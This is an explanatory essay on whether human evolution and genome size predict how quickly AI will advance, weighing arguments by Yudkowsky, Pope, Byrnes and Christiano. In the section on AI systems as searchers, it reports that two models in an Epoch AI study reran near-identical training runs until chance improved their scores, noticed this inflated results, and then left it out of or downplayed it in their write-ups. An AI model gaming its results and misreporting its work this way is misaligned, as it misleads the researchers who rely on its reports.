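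Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some important thresholds, but he is extremely sceptical that those were the last. People can't add hardware to their brains, rewrite their own code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. Every invention is in a sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people keep inventing new things. He admits that records of past growth can hardly settle whether more thresholds lie ahead.

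His reply keeps an intelligence explosion possible, but it weakens the inference from chimpanzees. Rewriting one's own code is very different from learning to share knowledge. If the thresholds ahead are like rewriting code, we can infer little about how hard the next one will be from the small amount of DNA that took our ancestors past an earlier one.

### What AI systems already inherit

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues against using human evolution to predict AI progress at all. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields. People who expect one often cite how quickly humans pulled ahead of other animals. Pope thinks humans pulled ahead because culture removed a bottleneck that AI development doesn't have.

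Without culture, an animal passes on its genes but almost nothing it learned during its life. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it passes on the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, while evolution makes only one. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

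This is a very rough figure, because an update to a brain and a generation of selection aren't comparable units. Under Hledík and colleagues' limit, selection could store up to 144 bits per generation with modest variation in fitness. If each preserved brain update is worth one bit, culture's lead falls to a little over 800 times. That would still be enough to explain a sudden takeoff in human achievement, even if individual brains had improved gradually.

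AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result, whereas evolution worked as if it ran a learner for a billion steps, deleted it and made one small change to the next learner's design. Most new models do start from scratch, but Pope points out that each new leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier ones together would have used only 11 percent as much as the newest. Recovering everything they learned would therefore save relatively little computation.

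Pope also denies that a small change to the brain's architecture made humans so versatile. He attributes that versatility to science and other efforts that widened what the next generation could learn. His argument is about lost learning, whereas Paul Christiano's related "changing selection pressures" argument is about what evolution selected for.

Language models fit Pope's account well in one respect. Early human ancestors had little culture to learn from and limited skill at learning from it, and each shortage made the other worse. A language model has access to an enormous amount of human writing from the beginning. If it learns poorly from text, its developers can gradually improve it, and each improvement lets it learn more from that writing.

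But AI systems can lose learning after training too. A model may spend hours working out how to solve one customer's problem and retain nothing afterwards, unless someone saves the solution or uses it for further training. A method that pooled the lessons from millions of copies could recover a lot of this lost learning, though Pope considers it implausible that AI has so much to recover. Nobody knows how much this would add, since much of what the copies learn would be repetitive or useful only once.

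Yudkowsky's point about copying is stronger. Anyone who has the files can duplicate a trained network exactly, so the copy almost certainly keeps its skills. A human expert takes decades to train and can pass on only part of what they know. AI systems could therefore accumulate knowledge much faster than people, even though they would be building on human culture rather than starting from nothing as our ancestors did. Transferring a single skill between networks with different designs is harder, so this advantage is clearest for identical copies.

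Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, and describes two ways this might happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than people do. They could also collect their own training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly make learning orders of magnitude faster. Researchers can also test both processes on existing AI systems, which gives more direct evidence than comparing humans with apes.

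## Is a small change to an ape genome a small change to an AI system?

The human-specific genetic changes that matter plausibly fit in somewhere between a few tens of kilobytes and 3 megabytes. This is a conditional description length, meaning the amount of information needed to turn an ape into a human if you already have the ape. AI developers don't start with an ape, so the small size of the change is a poor reason to expect a small step in AI. Arguing from the whole human genome avoids this problem, but it raises the upper limit on the information needed from a few megabytes to about 750 megabytes.

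### A patch needs its program

Programmers often distribute a repair to a large program as a patch, a short file that lists which lines to change and what to replace them with. A patch of perhaps a hundred bytes might change "less than" to "less than or equal to" on line 4,120, and that may be enough to stop the program from crashing. But the patch can't run on its own. If someone applies it to a different program that does the same job, line 4,120 will contain something else, and the patch will fail or break something.

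A patch can also switch on far more code than it contains. Suppose a company ships a word processor with its spell-checker turned off. Changing a 0 to a 1 in a settings file turns on the spell-checker's 50,000 lines of code, but studying that change wouldn't teach anyone how to write a spell-checker.

In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation, which patches a language model by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. For GPT-3, which took up 350 gigabytes, the extra numbers took up about 35 megabytes. These numbers are corrections to the values that one training run produced, so adding them to a model with the same layout but a different training run would probably do little more than add noise.

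The same point can be put in symbols. Let *K*(*x* | *y*) be the length of the shortest description of *x* for someone who already has *y*. For any AI system *S*,

*K*(human | *S*) ≤ *K*(ape | *S*) + *K*(human | ape) + a small constant,

because one way to describe the human design is to describe the ape's and then list the edits. Comparing the two genomes limits only *K*(human | ape). The other term, *K*(ape | *S*), is the cost of describing an ape to someone who has only the AI system. If the system shares little with an ape's brain, that cost could be nearly as large as describing the ape from nothing.

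The inequality gives only an upper bound on the size of the step, so it doesn't prove that the step is large. A developer can use any design that reaches human level, and may be able to get to one from *S* by a short route that doesn't pass near an ape's design. But the genetic difference gives no reason to think such a route exists.

Some genetic edits carry over to an AI system, if people understand what they do and the AI system has a matching part. Several of the known human-specific changes make the cortex produce more neurons, and an engineer can translate that into a bigger network by changing a line or two of code. But AI developers already know how to do this, and they are limited mostly by the cost of hardware. A change to the synaptic learning rule would be more valuable to them, but if human evolution made one, nobody yet knows how to state it in terms that apply outside a brain.

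### Small edits with large effects

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. Achondroplasia, the most common form of short-limbed dwarfism, nearly always comes from the same single-letter change in FGFR3, a gene for a receptor that slows bone growth. The change replaces one amino acid and makes the receptor too active. Men with the condition are about 130 centimetres tall on average. Specifying one of the 3.1 billion letters in the genome takes about 32 bits and specifying its replacement takes fewer than 2, so the edit can be described in little more than 4 bytes.

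Unlike most monkeys, apes, including humans, have no tails. In 2024 Bo Xia, Itai Yanai and colleagues traced the loss to an insertion in TBXT, a gene that helps form the tail. The inserted DNA was an Alu element, a sequence of about 300 letters that copies itself around primate genomes. It entered the gene in an ancestor of the apes around 25 million years ago. It pairs with another Alu element nearby, so cells often leave out a section of the gene's RNA message. When the team engineered mice to make the shortened message alongside the normal one, some had short tails and others had none.

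Spelling out 300 letters of DNA takes 75 bytes. But the genome already held many near-identical Alu elements, so an instruction to copy one to a new place takes only about 9 bytes. A contributor to the online discussion *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* similarly argues that evolution can copy, merge and shuffle existing parts, so a complicated brain design may need very few bits, just as a few lines in a high-level programming language can do a great deal.

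Both mutations disrupt something that earlier evolution had built, and disrupting a structure such as a tail is easier than evolving one. They are evidence that small edits can have large effects, but only weak evidence that such edits can create new abilities. A closer parallel would be a change to a gene that controls many others. A post on OUPblog describes growing interest in whether a few such "master-controller" genes are responsible for the many differences between human and ape brains, and mentions a regulator of synapse formation as one candidate.

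The effect of a change also depends on the system being changed. The gene ARHGAP11B affects progenitor cells differently in mice and ferrets, even though both species' cells read DNA the same way ours do, and an AI system has no progenitor cells for it to affect.

### Deutsch's version and the missing chimpanzee

The physicist David Deutsch made a version of the genetic-difference argument in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. He thinks a general intelligence differs in kind from other programs because it can create new explanations. Since humans have this ability and apes don't, he concludes that the information for how to achieve it must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

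A forum post about the essay, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, suggests that the mother's body may supply some of the information by controlling which genes are active in the foetus. The poster suggests that growing babies entirely outside the womb would settle the question. But a human mother's body is largely a product of human DNA, so most of the information it adds would still come from the genetic difference. The poster's other worry, that culture supplies part of the ability, is more serious.

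A reader in the same discussion identifies a deeper problem with Deutsch's reasoning, which the reader summarises as "humans = chimps + X", with intelligence found somewhere inside X. Suppose instead that intelligence needs four components, A, B, C and D, and that humans have all four but chimpanzees lack D. D then accounts for the whole difference between the species, but it is useless without the other components. On this view, the small genetic difference means that someone genetically engineering smarter chimpanzees could leave most of their genes alone. The small difference doesn't help someone building a machine, because nobody knows how to build A, B and C.

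Deutsch could accept all this and still be right that D is small. But he is mistaken to say that the information for achieving the ability lies in the difference, because most of it may lie in what the two species share. Similarly, two copies of a word processor may differ only in the 1 that turns on the spell-checker, even though both contain the code for checking spelling.

Another reader thought that AI systems lacked the abilities of apes rather than the abilities that separate humans from apes, and that combining an ape's abilities with those AI already had would produce a strong AI. If so, most of the remaining work is to reproduce the ape abilities that the genetic-difference argument takes for granted. Language models have since become far better than any ape at mathematics and programming, without anyone first building a system with a chimpanzee's abilities. The lack of such a system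 is therefore less of an obstacle to AI, but the small changes that separate humans from chimpanzees are also less relevant.

### Starting from the whole genome

Byrnes's main argument in *Foom & Doom 1* is that the algorithm of the whole human brain must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The genome contains everything that evolved for the brain, including whatever came from apes, fish and worms, so it includes A, B, C and D. This limit on complexity would therefore apply even if an AI developer started with nothing, and the argument doesn't depend on how little humans differ from apes.

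That gives a much looser limit of 750 megabytes, the size of one copy of the human genome. Nearly every cell has two copies, but they differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so describing the second given the first adds around 5 megabytes. The whole-genome limit is 250 times the highest plausible figure for the human-specific changes that matter, and nearly 28,000 times the 27 kilobytes for 10,000 selected changes.

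If Yudkowsky is right that at least 90 percent of the genome is junk, the limit falls to 75 megabytes. Much of that must go to building livers, bones and immune systems. But these reductions are estimates, whereas the 750-megabyte figure follows directly from the length of the DNA.

At 40 characters a line, the genome's 750 megabytes would hold nearly 19 million lines of computer code. Teams of programmers have written software on that scale, so the limit counts against the idea that the brain's design is too complicated for people to write down, but it doesn't imply that the design is simple. Byrnes himself notes, in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would still fit his definition of a brain that learns from scratch. The genome could hold all of those algorithms at 15 kilobytes each.

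Byrnes doesn't believe the cortex is like that, and he has other reasons for expecting a simple core. Humans worked out quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the problems our ancestors faced. He can see how an algorithm could do this by relying on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, but not how a collection of special-purpose parts could. He also argues that an AI wouldn't need all of the brain's design, because some infants recover fully from brain damage and some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum.

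The argument from quantum mechanics has some force, but a general-purpose system can still be complicated. Modern processors run programs their designers never imagined, and they contain billions of transistors. Much of that complexity is there for speed, since a very slow general-purpose processor needs only one or two thousand logic gates. The brain could similarly use a simple principle that works well only with many refinements. Byrnes would answer that researchers can copy the refinements from the neuroscience literature, but they can do so only if they recognise which ones matter.

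### Who reads the DNA?

A common objection is that DNA means nothing without a cell to read it. Readers made this objection to Malmesbury's essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, which argues that a human is simpler than Microsoft Word because the human genome is a smaller file. Aliens who received a human genome with no instructions couldn't build a human from it. One reader guessed that lizard DNA in a human egg wouldn't produce a lizard either.

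The objection is correct in principle, because description length depends on the language. Solving a system of linear equations takes one line in Octave, a language for numerical work, but a small project in Basic. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, that of an interpreter for the first language written in the second, and the interpreter for DNA is a cell inside a mother's body.

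The genome encodes most of this interpreter. It contains the genes for the molecules that copy and read DNA and build proteins from it, and for the womb in which the embryo grows. Another reader therefore called the genome "self-hosting", like a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) written in the language it translates. Word, by contrast, relies on a processor and an operating system that aren't in its file. The reply doesn't address the fact that a genome still needs a living cell, just as a self-hosting compiler needs a working copy to translate it the first time.

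One contributor guessed that translating from DNA into the programming language C adds a fixed overhead of no more than 1 to 10 megabytes. Nobody has measured it. If the guess is even roughly right, the overhead is negligible compared with 750 megabytes, but it could be larger than all the human-specific changes that matter. The objection therefore barely weakens Byrnes's version but is a much more serious problem for the version that starts from chimpanzees.

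Some readers suspected that growing an embryo adds design information, because protein folding and cell division are so complicated. The reply in the discussion was an analogy to the game Minecraft, which takes a short number called a seed and generates a whole landscape that looks far more complicated. If specifying a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot takes 100 bits, a player would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find one that produces it, so the seed itself needs about 100 bits. Likewise, random DNA makes proteins that fold in complicated ways but do nothing useful.

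### What the limit applies to

The genome limits the brain's innate design. In Byrnes's account, this design consists of the rules for learning and for acting on what the brain has learned, the large-scale wiring, settings such as how fast each region learns, and reflexes and drives. For example, one connection deep in the brain makes a starving animal burn less energy on keeping warm. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins favours that connection over thousands of useless ones, so some DNA must specify it. The whole body has only about 25,000 genes, so there can't be very many connections like it.

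The limit rules out some designs. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. Even if the genome encoded nothing else, it would have about an eighth of a bit per cell, but choosing one of a dozen nearby inputs takes more than three and a half bits. Byrnes concludes that the fine wiring is random and that later stages have to learn to use it. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of similar cells.

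But the limit doesn't apply to experience. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code a programmer writes to train an AI system, a lifetime of learning to the training itself, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. A short training program can produce terabytes of learned content. A three-month-old baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn from. A developer with a perfect copy of the innate design would still have to provide equivalent experience.

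The genome's size also doesn't limit how much computation the design needs. A program of a few lines can run for centuries, and the slow processor with a thousand or two gates would eventually finish any calculation that fits in its memory. The genome could be just as small if the true requirement were a million times higher than Byrnes's estimate of one gaming graphics card. The number of bits in a finished design also doesn't determine how many trials it takes to find one.

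## Is a design that takes few bits to write down easy to find?

A short design can be extremely hard to find. The number of trials or the amount of computation needed to find it is separate from its description length. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, but someone guessing blindly faces 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, nearly 800 million times the age of the universe.

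Feedback can make the same search easy. Suppose a badly made lock clicks whenever one of the key's 16 bytes is right. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a guesser can settle them one at a time in at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, tries. If the lock clicks only when a whole half of the key is right, each half takes up to 2^64 tries, and a machine that makes a trillion tries a second needs up to about 14 months for both. The key has 128 bits in every case, but the number of tries depends on how much of it the guesser must get right before getting any feedback.

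The difficulty of the search also depends on how many answers are acceptable. If the lock opened for any key ending in ten zeros, random guessing would take about a thousand tries on average. A design's length therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of trials, which is 2^*n* for a design of *n* bits. For the 27 kilobytes that 10,000 selected changes would fill, that limit is a number with some 65,000 digits, which is too large to be useful for planning.

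A clever method may also find a solution faster than guessing. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains the best-known open question about this, P versus NP, which is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most researchers think they can't. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers to check their product. Recovering the primes from the product seems to be very hard, though nobody has proved that it is.

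The length of a calculation's description is a poor guide to how much computation it takes, as a related conjecture illustrates. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of it in November 2026. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. For a table of 30 rows, both formulas have about 2.7 × 10^32 terms, but a standard shortcut gets the determinant in roughly 9,000 multiplications. The proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent as tables grow.

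### Why evolution didn't have to guess

Natural selection favors partial solutions. An ape with a slightly better memory may leave slightly more descendants, even if it is still far from human intelligence. If the human line averaged 100,000 individuals over 260,000 generations, about 26 billion of them have lived since the split from chimpanzees. That many blind guesses would almost certainly fail to find a working design among a 65,000-digit number of possibilities, unless a great many of them worked equally well.

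Yudkowsky uses formulas from population genetics to estimate how likely each rewarded step is to succeed and how long it takes. A mutation with an advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading, because most new mutations disappear by bad luck while few individuals carry them. If it gets past that stage, the number of carriers grows by a fraction *s* each generation, so the mutation takes about ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach a large share of a population of *N*, and about as long again to replace the remaining non-carriers. Together, these two periods add up to the 875 generations for a 3 percent advantage among 500,000 individuals.

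A useful mutation can take much longer to appear than to spread. With about 100 new mutations per child and 3.1 billion letters in the genome, a particular letter changes in a particular way about once in 93 million births. If that change gives a 3 percent advantage, it spreads only 6 percent of the times it appears, so it takes about 1.5 billion births to produce one that spreads. In a population of 100,000, that is about 15,000 generations, followed by fewer than 800 for the mutation to spread. But the same births also produced mutations at every other letter in the genome, and often many different mutations could do the same job.

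Suppose two particular letter changes help only when they occur together. If both have to arise in the same birth, the expected wait is about 1.4 × 10^17 births, over five million times as many as the human line has had. The wait can be shorter if one change has already become common by chance, but selection doesn't favor either change on its own.

Evolution was therefore likely to find changes that helped on their own, which fits the many adjustments to existing genes that biologists have found. Our ancestors must have followed a path of useful steps from ape to human, but each step was useful because it helped an animal that already had an ape's brain and body leave more descendants. An AI developer looking for the same learning algorithm may find that implementing half of it doesn't improve any test score.

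### What the last step cost

One way to measure the whole search is to count the computation in all those brains. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a twenty-year life takes 6.3 × 10^23 operations, and 26 billion such lives take about 1.6 × 10^34.

Every input to this calculation is uncertain. Byrnes considers 10^14 operations a second more than enough for a human brain, while Yudkowsky mentions a crude estimate of 10^16. The average population could have been 10,000 or 500,000. The total is 1.6 × 10^32 operations with both low figures and 8 × 10^35 with both high ones. It would be lower if we allowed for smaller brains, which our ancestors had for most of the period, and for shorter lives, since many children died young and the average life may have been well under 20 years. But the total leaves out the world in which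 these individuals lived and competed. Anyone repeating the process on computers would have to simulate that too, and would need an ape to start from.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a model released in July 2025. Computation in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs in late 2026 took a few times 10^27 operations, and evolution's last step took several million times more. At the same rate, training runs would reach that amount in about another ten years, though a shortage of electricity or money might stop the growth first.

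In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate for all of evolution since the first neurons, as part of a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She got about 10^41 operations, most of them in tiny animals such as worms. On that estimate, the step from the common ancestor to humans took about one six-millionth of the total.

These totals are what evolution used, and a better method could need far less. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and their developers used only a tiny fraction of either total to build them. Much of the difference comes from training on human writing, which gave the models the results of our ancestors' search without having to repeat it. It is unclear how much search an engineer would need to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

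### What engineers can save

Yudkowsky uses the freely rotating wheel to show what foresight can do. Wheels are very efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, a molecule that helps cells store energy. But evolution has almost never produced them, because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel, notice that the axle will stick, and correct the drawing before building anything. Yudkowsky also asks readers to imagine that every 2 percent improvement to car engines took a thousand generations to adopt and had only a 4 percent chance of being adopted.

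Knowledge can enormously reduce the number of trials needed. In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second. Kasparov considered about two moves a second, by Yudkowsky's figure. He lost the match but won one of the six games and drew three. He could ignore nearly every possible move because decades of play had taught him which ones were worth considering.

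Engineers also get clearer feedback on whether a change helps. Whether an animal leaves descendants depends on its genes, but also on droughts, infections and many other things. If the number of surviving offspring varies by about as much as its average, distinguishing a mutation's 3 percent advantage from luck takes around 9,000 individuals with the mutation and 9,000 without it. An AI researcher can repeat an experiment under identical conditions, abandon a bad idea after an hour and send a good one to colleagues the same day.

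Gradients save even more computation. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works out whether to raise or lower each adjustable number in the network to reduce the error. Testing a billion numbers one at a time would take a billion runs of the network, while calculating the whole gradient takes about as much computation as three runs.

However, this saving applies mostly to learned content. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a network whose layout and training rules somebody has already chosen. Evolution was searching for the learning algorithm itself, and researchers still look for better algorithms mostly by training a network with each candidate. A lab with 10^27 operations could test 100,000 designs at 10^22 operations each, compared with 26 billion lives on the human line. If the missing design outperforms existing ones only in much larger networks, the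 lab could run far fewer tests with the same number of operations.

Evolved designs may also be hard for people to invent. One of Byrnes's readers objected that the information in the genome is probably compressed. A well-compressed file has no patterns left that could be used to shorten it, so knowing half of it doesn't help you guess the other half. A design of a few kilobytes could therefore contain many unrelated ideas, unlike a few kilobytes of tidy computer code. Byrnes replied that he doesn't expect anyone to discover human-level AI by studying the genome, and that he mentioned its size only because it limits how complicated the brain's algorithm can be.

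His reply addresses the problem of reading the design but not of inventing it. Evolution keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone can make sense of the parts. The genome's many repeats show that it is far from perfectly compressed, and nobody knows whether the parts that build the brain are more compressed. If the learning algorithm is a collection of tricks that each help a little, researchers can find them separately. A few tricks that work only in combination could be much harder to find, even if they took fewer bits to write down.

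### Short answers that took decades

Byrnes agrees that a simple core of intelligence could be difficult to find. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he answers the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have built it. He points out that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. He also thinks an eventual proof might be short, since many proofs that took a great deal of work to discover look elegant in hindsight.

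Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof has 17 million lines of code, slightly fewer than the 19 million or so that the human genome would fill. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. Somebody may find a much shorter proof, but for now the Riemann hypothesis is an example of a question that is short to state but has a very long answer.

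Two other results from 2026 suit Byrnes's argument better. The first is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, one can undo the map near every point, and the conjecture was that a single map of the same kind would then undo it everywhere (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). A counterexample is a list of formulas that can be checked with routine algebra, but the search for one lasted more than 80 years.

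The second is the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every operator of a certain kind, roughly an infinitely large version of a matrix, must send some smaller part of its space into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. According to Antipov (2026), *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, the paper is five pages long. At one bit per letter, that is perhaps two kilobytes, less than a tenth of the estimate for 10,000 selected genetic changes.

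The five pages are short only for a reader who already knows the subject. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the formal version depends on nearly 56,000 definitions, theorems and other entries, most of them from a library that mathematicians had already built. The two kilobytes are therefore a conditional description length, like the difference between an ape genome and a human one. Mathematicians did not find the answer for decades, even though they had the library.

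An idea that took a long time to appear wasn't always hard to find. Byrnes also mentions wheels on suitcases, which were technically possible long before they became common. Hardly anyone was looking for them, so the delay is little evidence of how many attempts a determined inventor would have needed. His example of Judea Pearl's work on causality is better evidence that a simple idea can be hard to find, because statisticians had argued about cause and effect for decades before Pearl and others provided a simple framework. Byrnes concedes that technologies with the potential for enormous profit rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier. Companies now spend billions of dollars looking for better AI methods. Each year that they fail to find a simple core is evidence that it is hard to find or doesn't exist.

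### AI systems as searchers

AI systems are becoming important to this search, and they have done best where results are easy to check. A program such as Lean can check a proof without a human reading it. It can also check each step separately, so an AI system can get useful feedback before the proof is finished. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which its models had produced from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis took Alpöge months of repeated work with Claude.

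Some machine-learning tasks also provide quick feedback. In one competition, entrants train a small image-recognition network to a set accuracy as fast as possible. A run takes seconds, so testers can average 200 of them to remove most of the noise. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable improved on the previous best solution. The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on that solution, so they started from an earlier one. Most of their speedup came from cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

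Inventing a new training method is a closer test of whether AI systems can find short designs. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could invent a method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had ever seen the technique, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

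GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol reached 35 percent on a generous assessment, but the score fell when adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. They concluded in their reasoning that this would inflate the results, but Sol's write-up omitted the repeats and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

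Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read the original paper during training, but neither matched its result. Astra got the highest score of the models tested by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the paper's result when Epoch gave it the text. Even with a full description, getting the method to work takes further trials.

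The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Researchers publish the ideas that work, so the human method was a success selected from many teams' attempts, an unknown number of which failed. An ordinary research group with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched it either. The comparison also used only one method, and the percentages could be very different for another.

A second study supports the same conclusion. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other failings, the agents were poor at abandoning an approach that wasn't working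 and unimaginative when a study's design turned out to be flawed. Foresight should save an engineer from wasting trials in these ways.

These results may not hold for long. Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found fast progress in the relevant skills in November. Better models could run more experiments and choose them more wisely, which would help most with methods that can be improved a little at a time. But Byrnes expects his simple core to look irrelevant until it is nearly complete. If he is right, an AI doing the research would get as little guidance from the usual test scores as a human does.

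## Does evolution's quick last step mean a quick last step for engineers?

Animals have had nervous systems for around 600 million years, and the human line split from the chimpanzee line in about the last 1 percent of that time. This is decent evidence that no enormous obstacle lies between an ape's brain and a human's, but much weaker evidence that AI developers would make the same advance quickly, or in a single step. Whether they would depends on why the changes that made humans hadn't happened earlier, which we can't learn from fossils.

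### Eighty years and then ninety

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 years to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and, by his figures, only about 1.8 million more to produce us. He argues that anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* could already build a cortex, a cerebellum and the areas that recognise objects. If human intelligence is a small addition to chimpanzee intelligence, it would be strange for engineers to build everything else and then struggle with that addition.

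Yudkowsky treats the difficulty natural selection faced as an upper limit on the difficulty engineers will face. Because engineers can plan ahead, unlike evolution, he expects each stage to be easier for them, though evolution started much earlier. He doesn't claim that the two timescales are proportional. If they were, and the first stage took engineers 80 years, the second would take about three months.

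But evolution improves brains faster in some periods than in others. Competition among human ancestors probably depended much more on intelligence than competition among scorpions does. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times stronger over the last 1.8 million years. Those years would then count as 1.8 billion, three times the earlier history of nervous systems. The proportional estimate for the second stretch would rise from three months to 240 years. Nobody knows how much stronger selection was, and if it was a hundred times stronger, the estimate would be 24 years.

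Yudkowsky replies that even much stronger selection can't have built much new machinery in so few generations. He adds that if brain improvements had become steadily less valuable to the animals that had them, few would have spread and human evolution would have stalled.

But an improvement can be valuable to an animal without adding much to its abilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of a species in which everyone tries to mate with the cleverest individual available, so being slightly cleverer than one's rivals brings a large reproductive advantage. An AI predicting a protein's shape gets no such advantage, so some of the changes that spread quickly among our ancestors may have added little that an engineer would want.

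He also argues from the absence of rivals. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, and chimpanzees might by now have a simple form of language. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest. But a species with only a small lead might also have no rivals, because it removed them. Our ancestors did have close rivals that disappeared, including the Neanderthals, but Neanderthals were too closely related to us to be an example of a separate species catching up.

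Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty curves for evolution and for engineers could have different shapes. Engineers might find everything up to *Homo erectus* far easier than evolution did, and the rest only slightly easier. The two stretches could then take engineers about the same amount of time, even though they outperformed evolution on both. He considers this unlikely because he knows of no evidence for such an irregularity. If it happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. Language models fit that description fairly well, so the possibility looks less far-fetched than it did in 2013.

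### What selection never rewarded in apes

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that changing selection pressures give a reason to expect the curves to differ. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring by finding food, avoiding predators and getting on with other chimpanzees. Skill at designing technology, doing science or building up culture makes little difference. These abilities overlap somewhat with the ones chimpanzees need, which is why evolution eventually produced humans. But the overlap is loose enough that, according to Christiano, we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at science or culture. Such changes could have gone unselected for millions of years because they brought no advantage at the time.

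The advantages of a skill can also change quickly. Once a group's way of life makes culture useful, selection begins to favour it, and genetic changes that it had not favoured before can spread one after another. The number of surviving offspring might rise gradually throughout this period, even though technology seems to appear suddenly.

One could object that evolution selects for reproductive success, and humans have been very successful at reproducing. Christiano answers that selection can't favour a skill for the benefits it will bring an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual who teaches others may gain almost nothing, even though the group gains enormously.

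AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. If a simple change would make a system much better at science, they have a reason to look for it from the start, and will probably find it while their systems are still weak. Christiano adds that technologies usually improve steadily in the ways people care about, though they often change abruptly in ways nobody is trying to improve. He therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly. On his account, what evolution selected for explains the sudden rise of humans, so we needn't suppose that intelligence improves differently from other technologies.

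Christiano expects what he calls a slow takeoff, but it would be very fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

### The same change, made early or late

Yudkowsky and Christiano can both accept that only simple changes separate humans from apes. They disagree about when developers would make the equivalent changes to an AI system.

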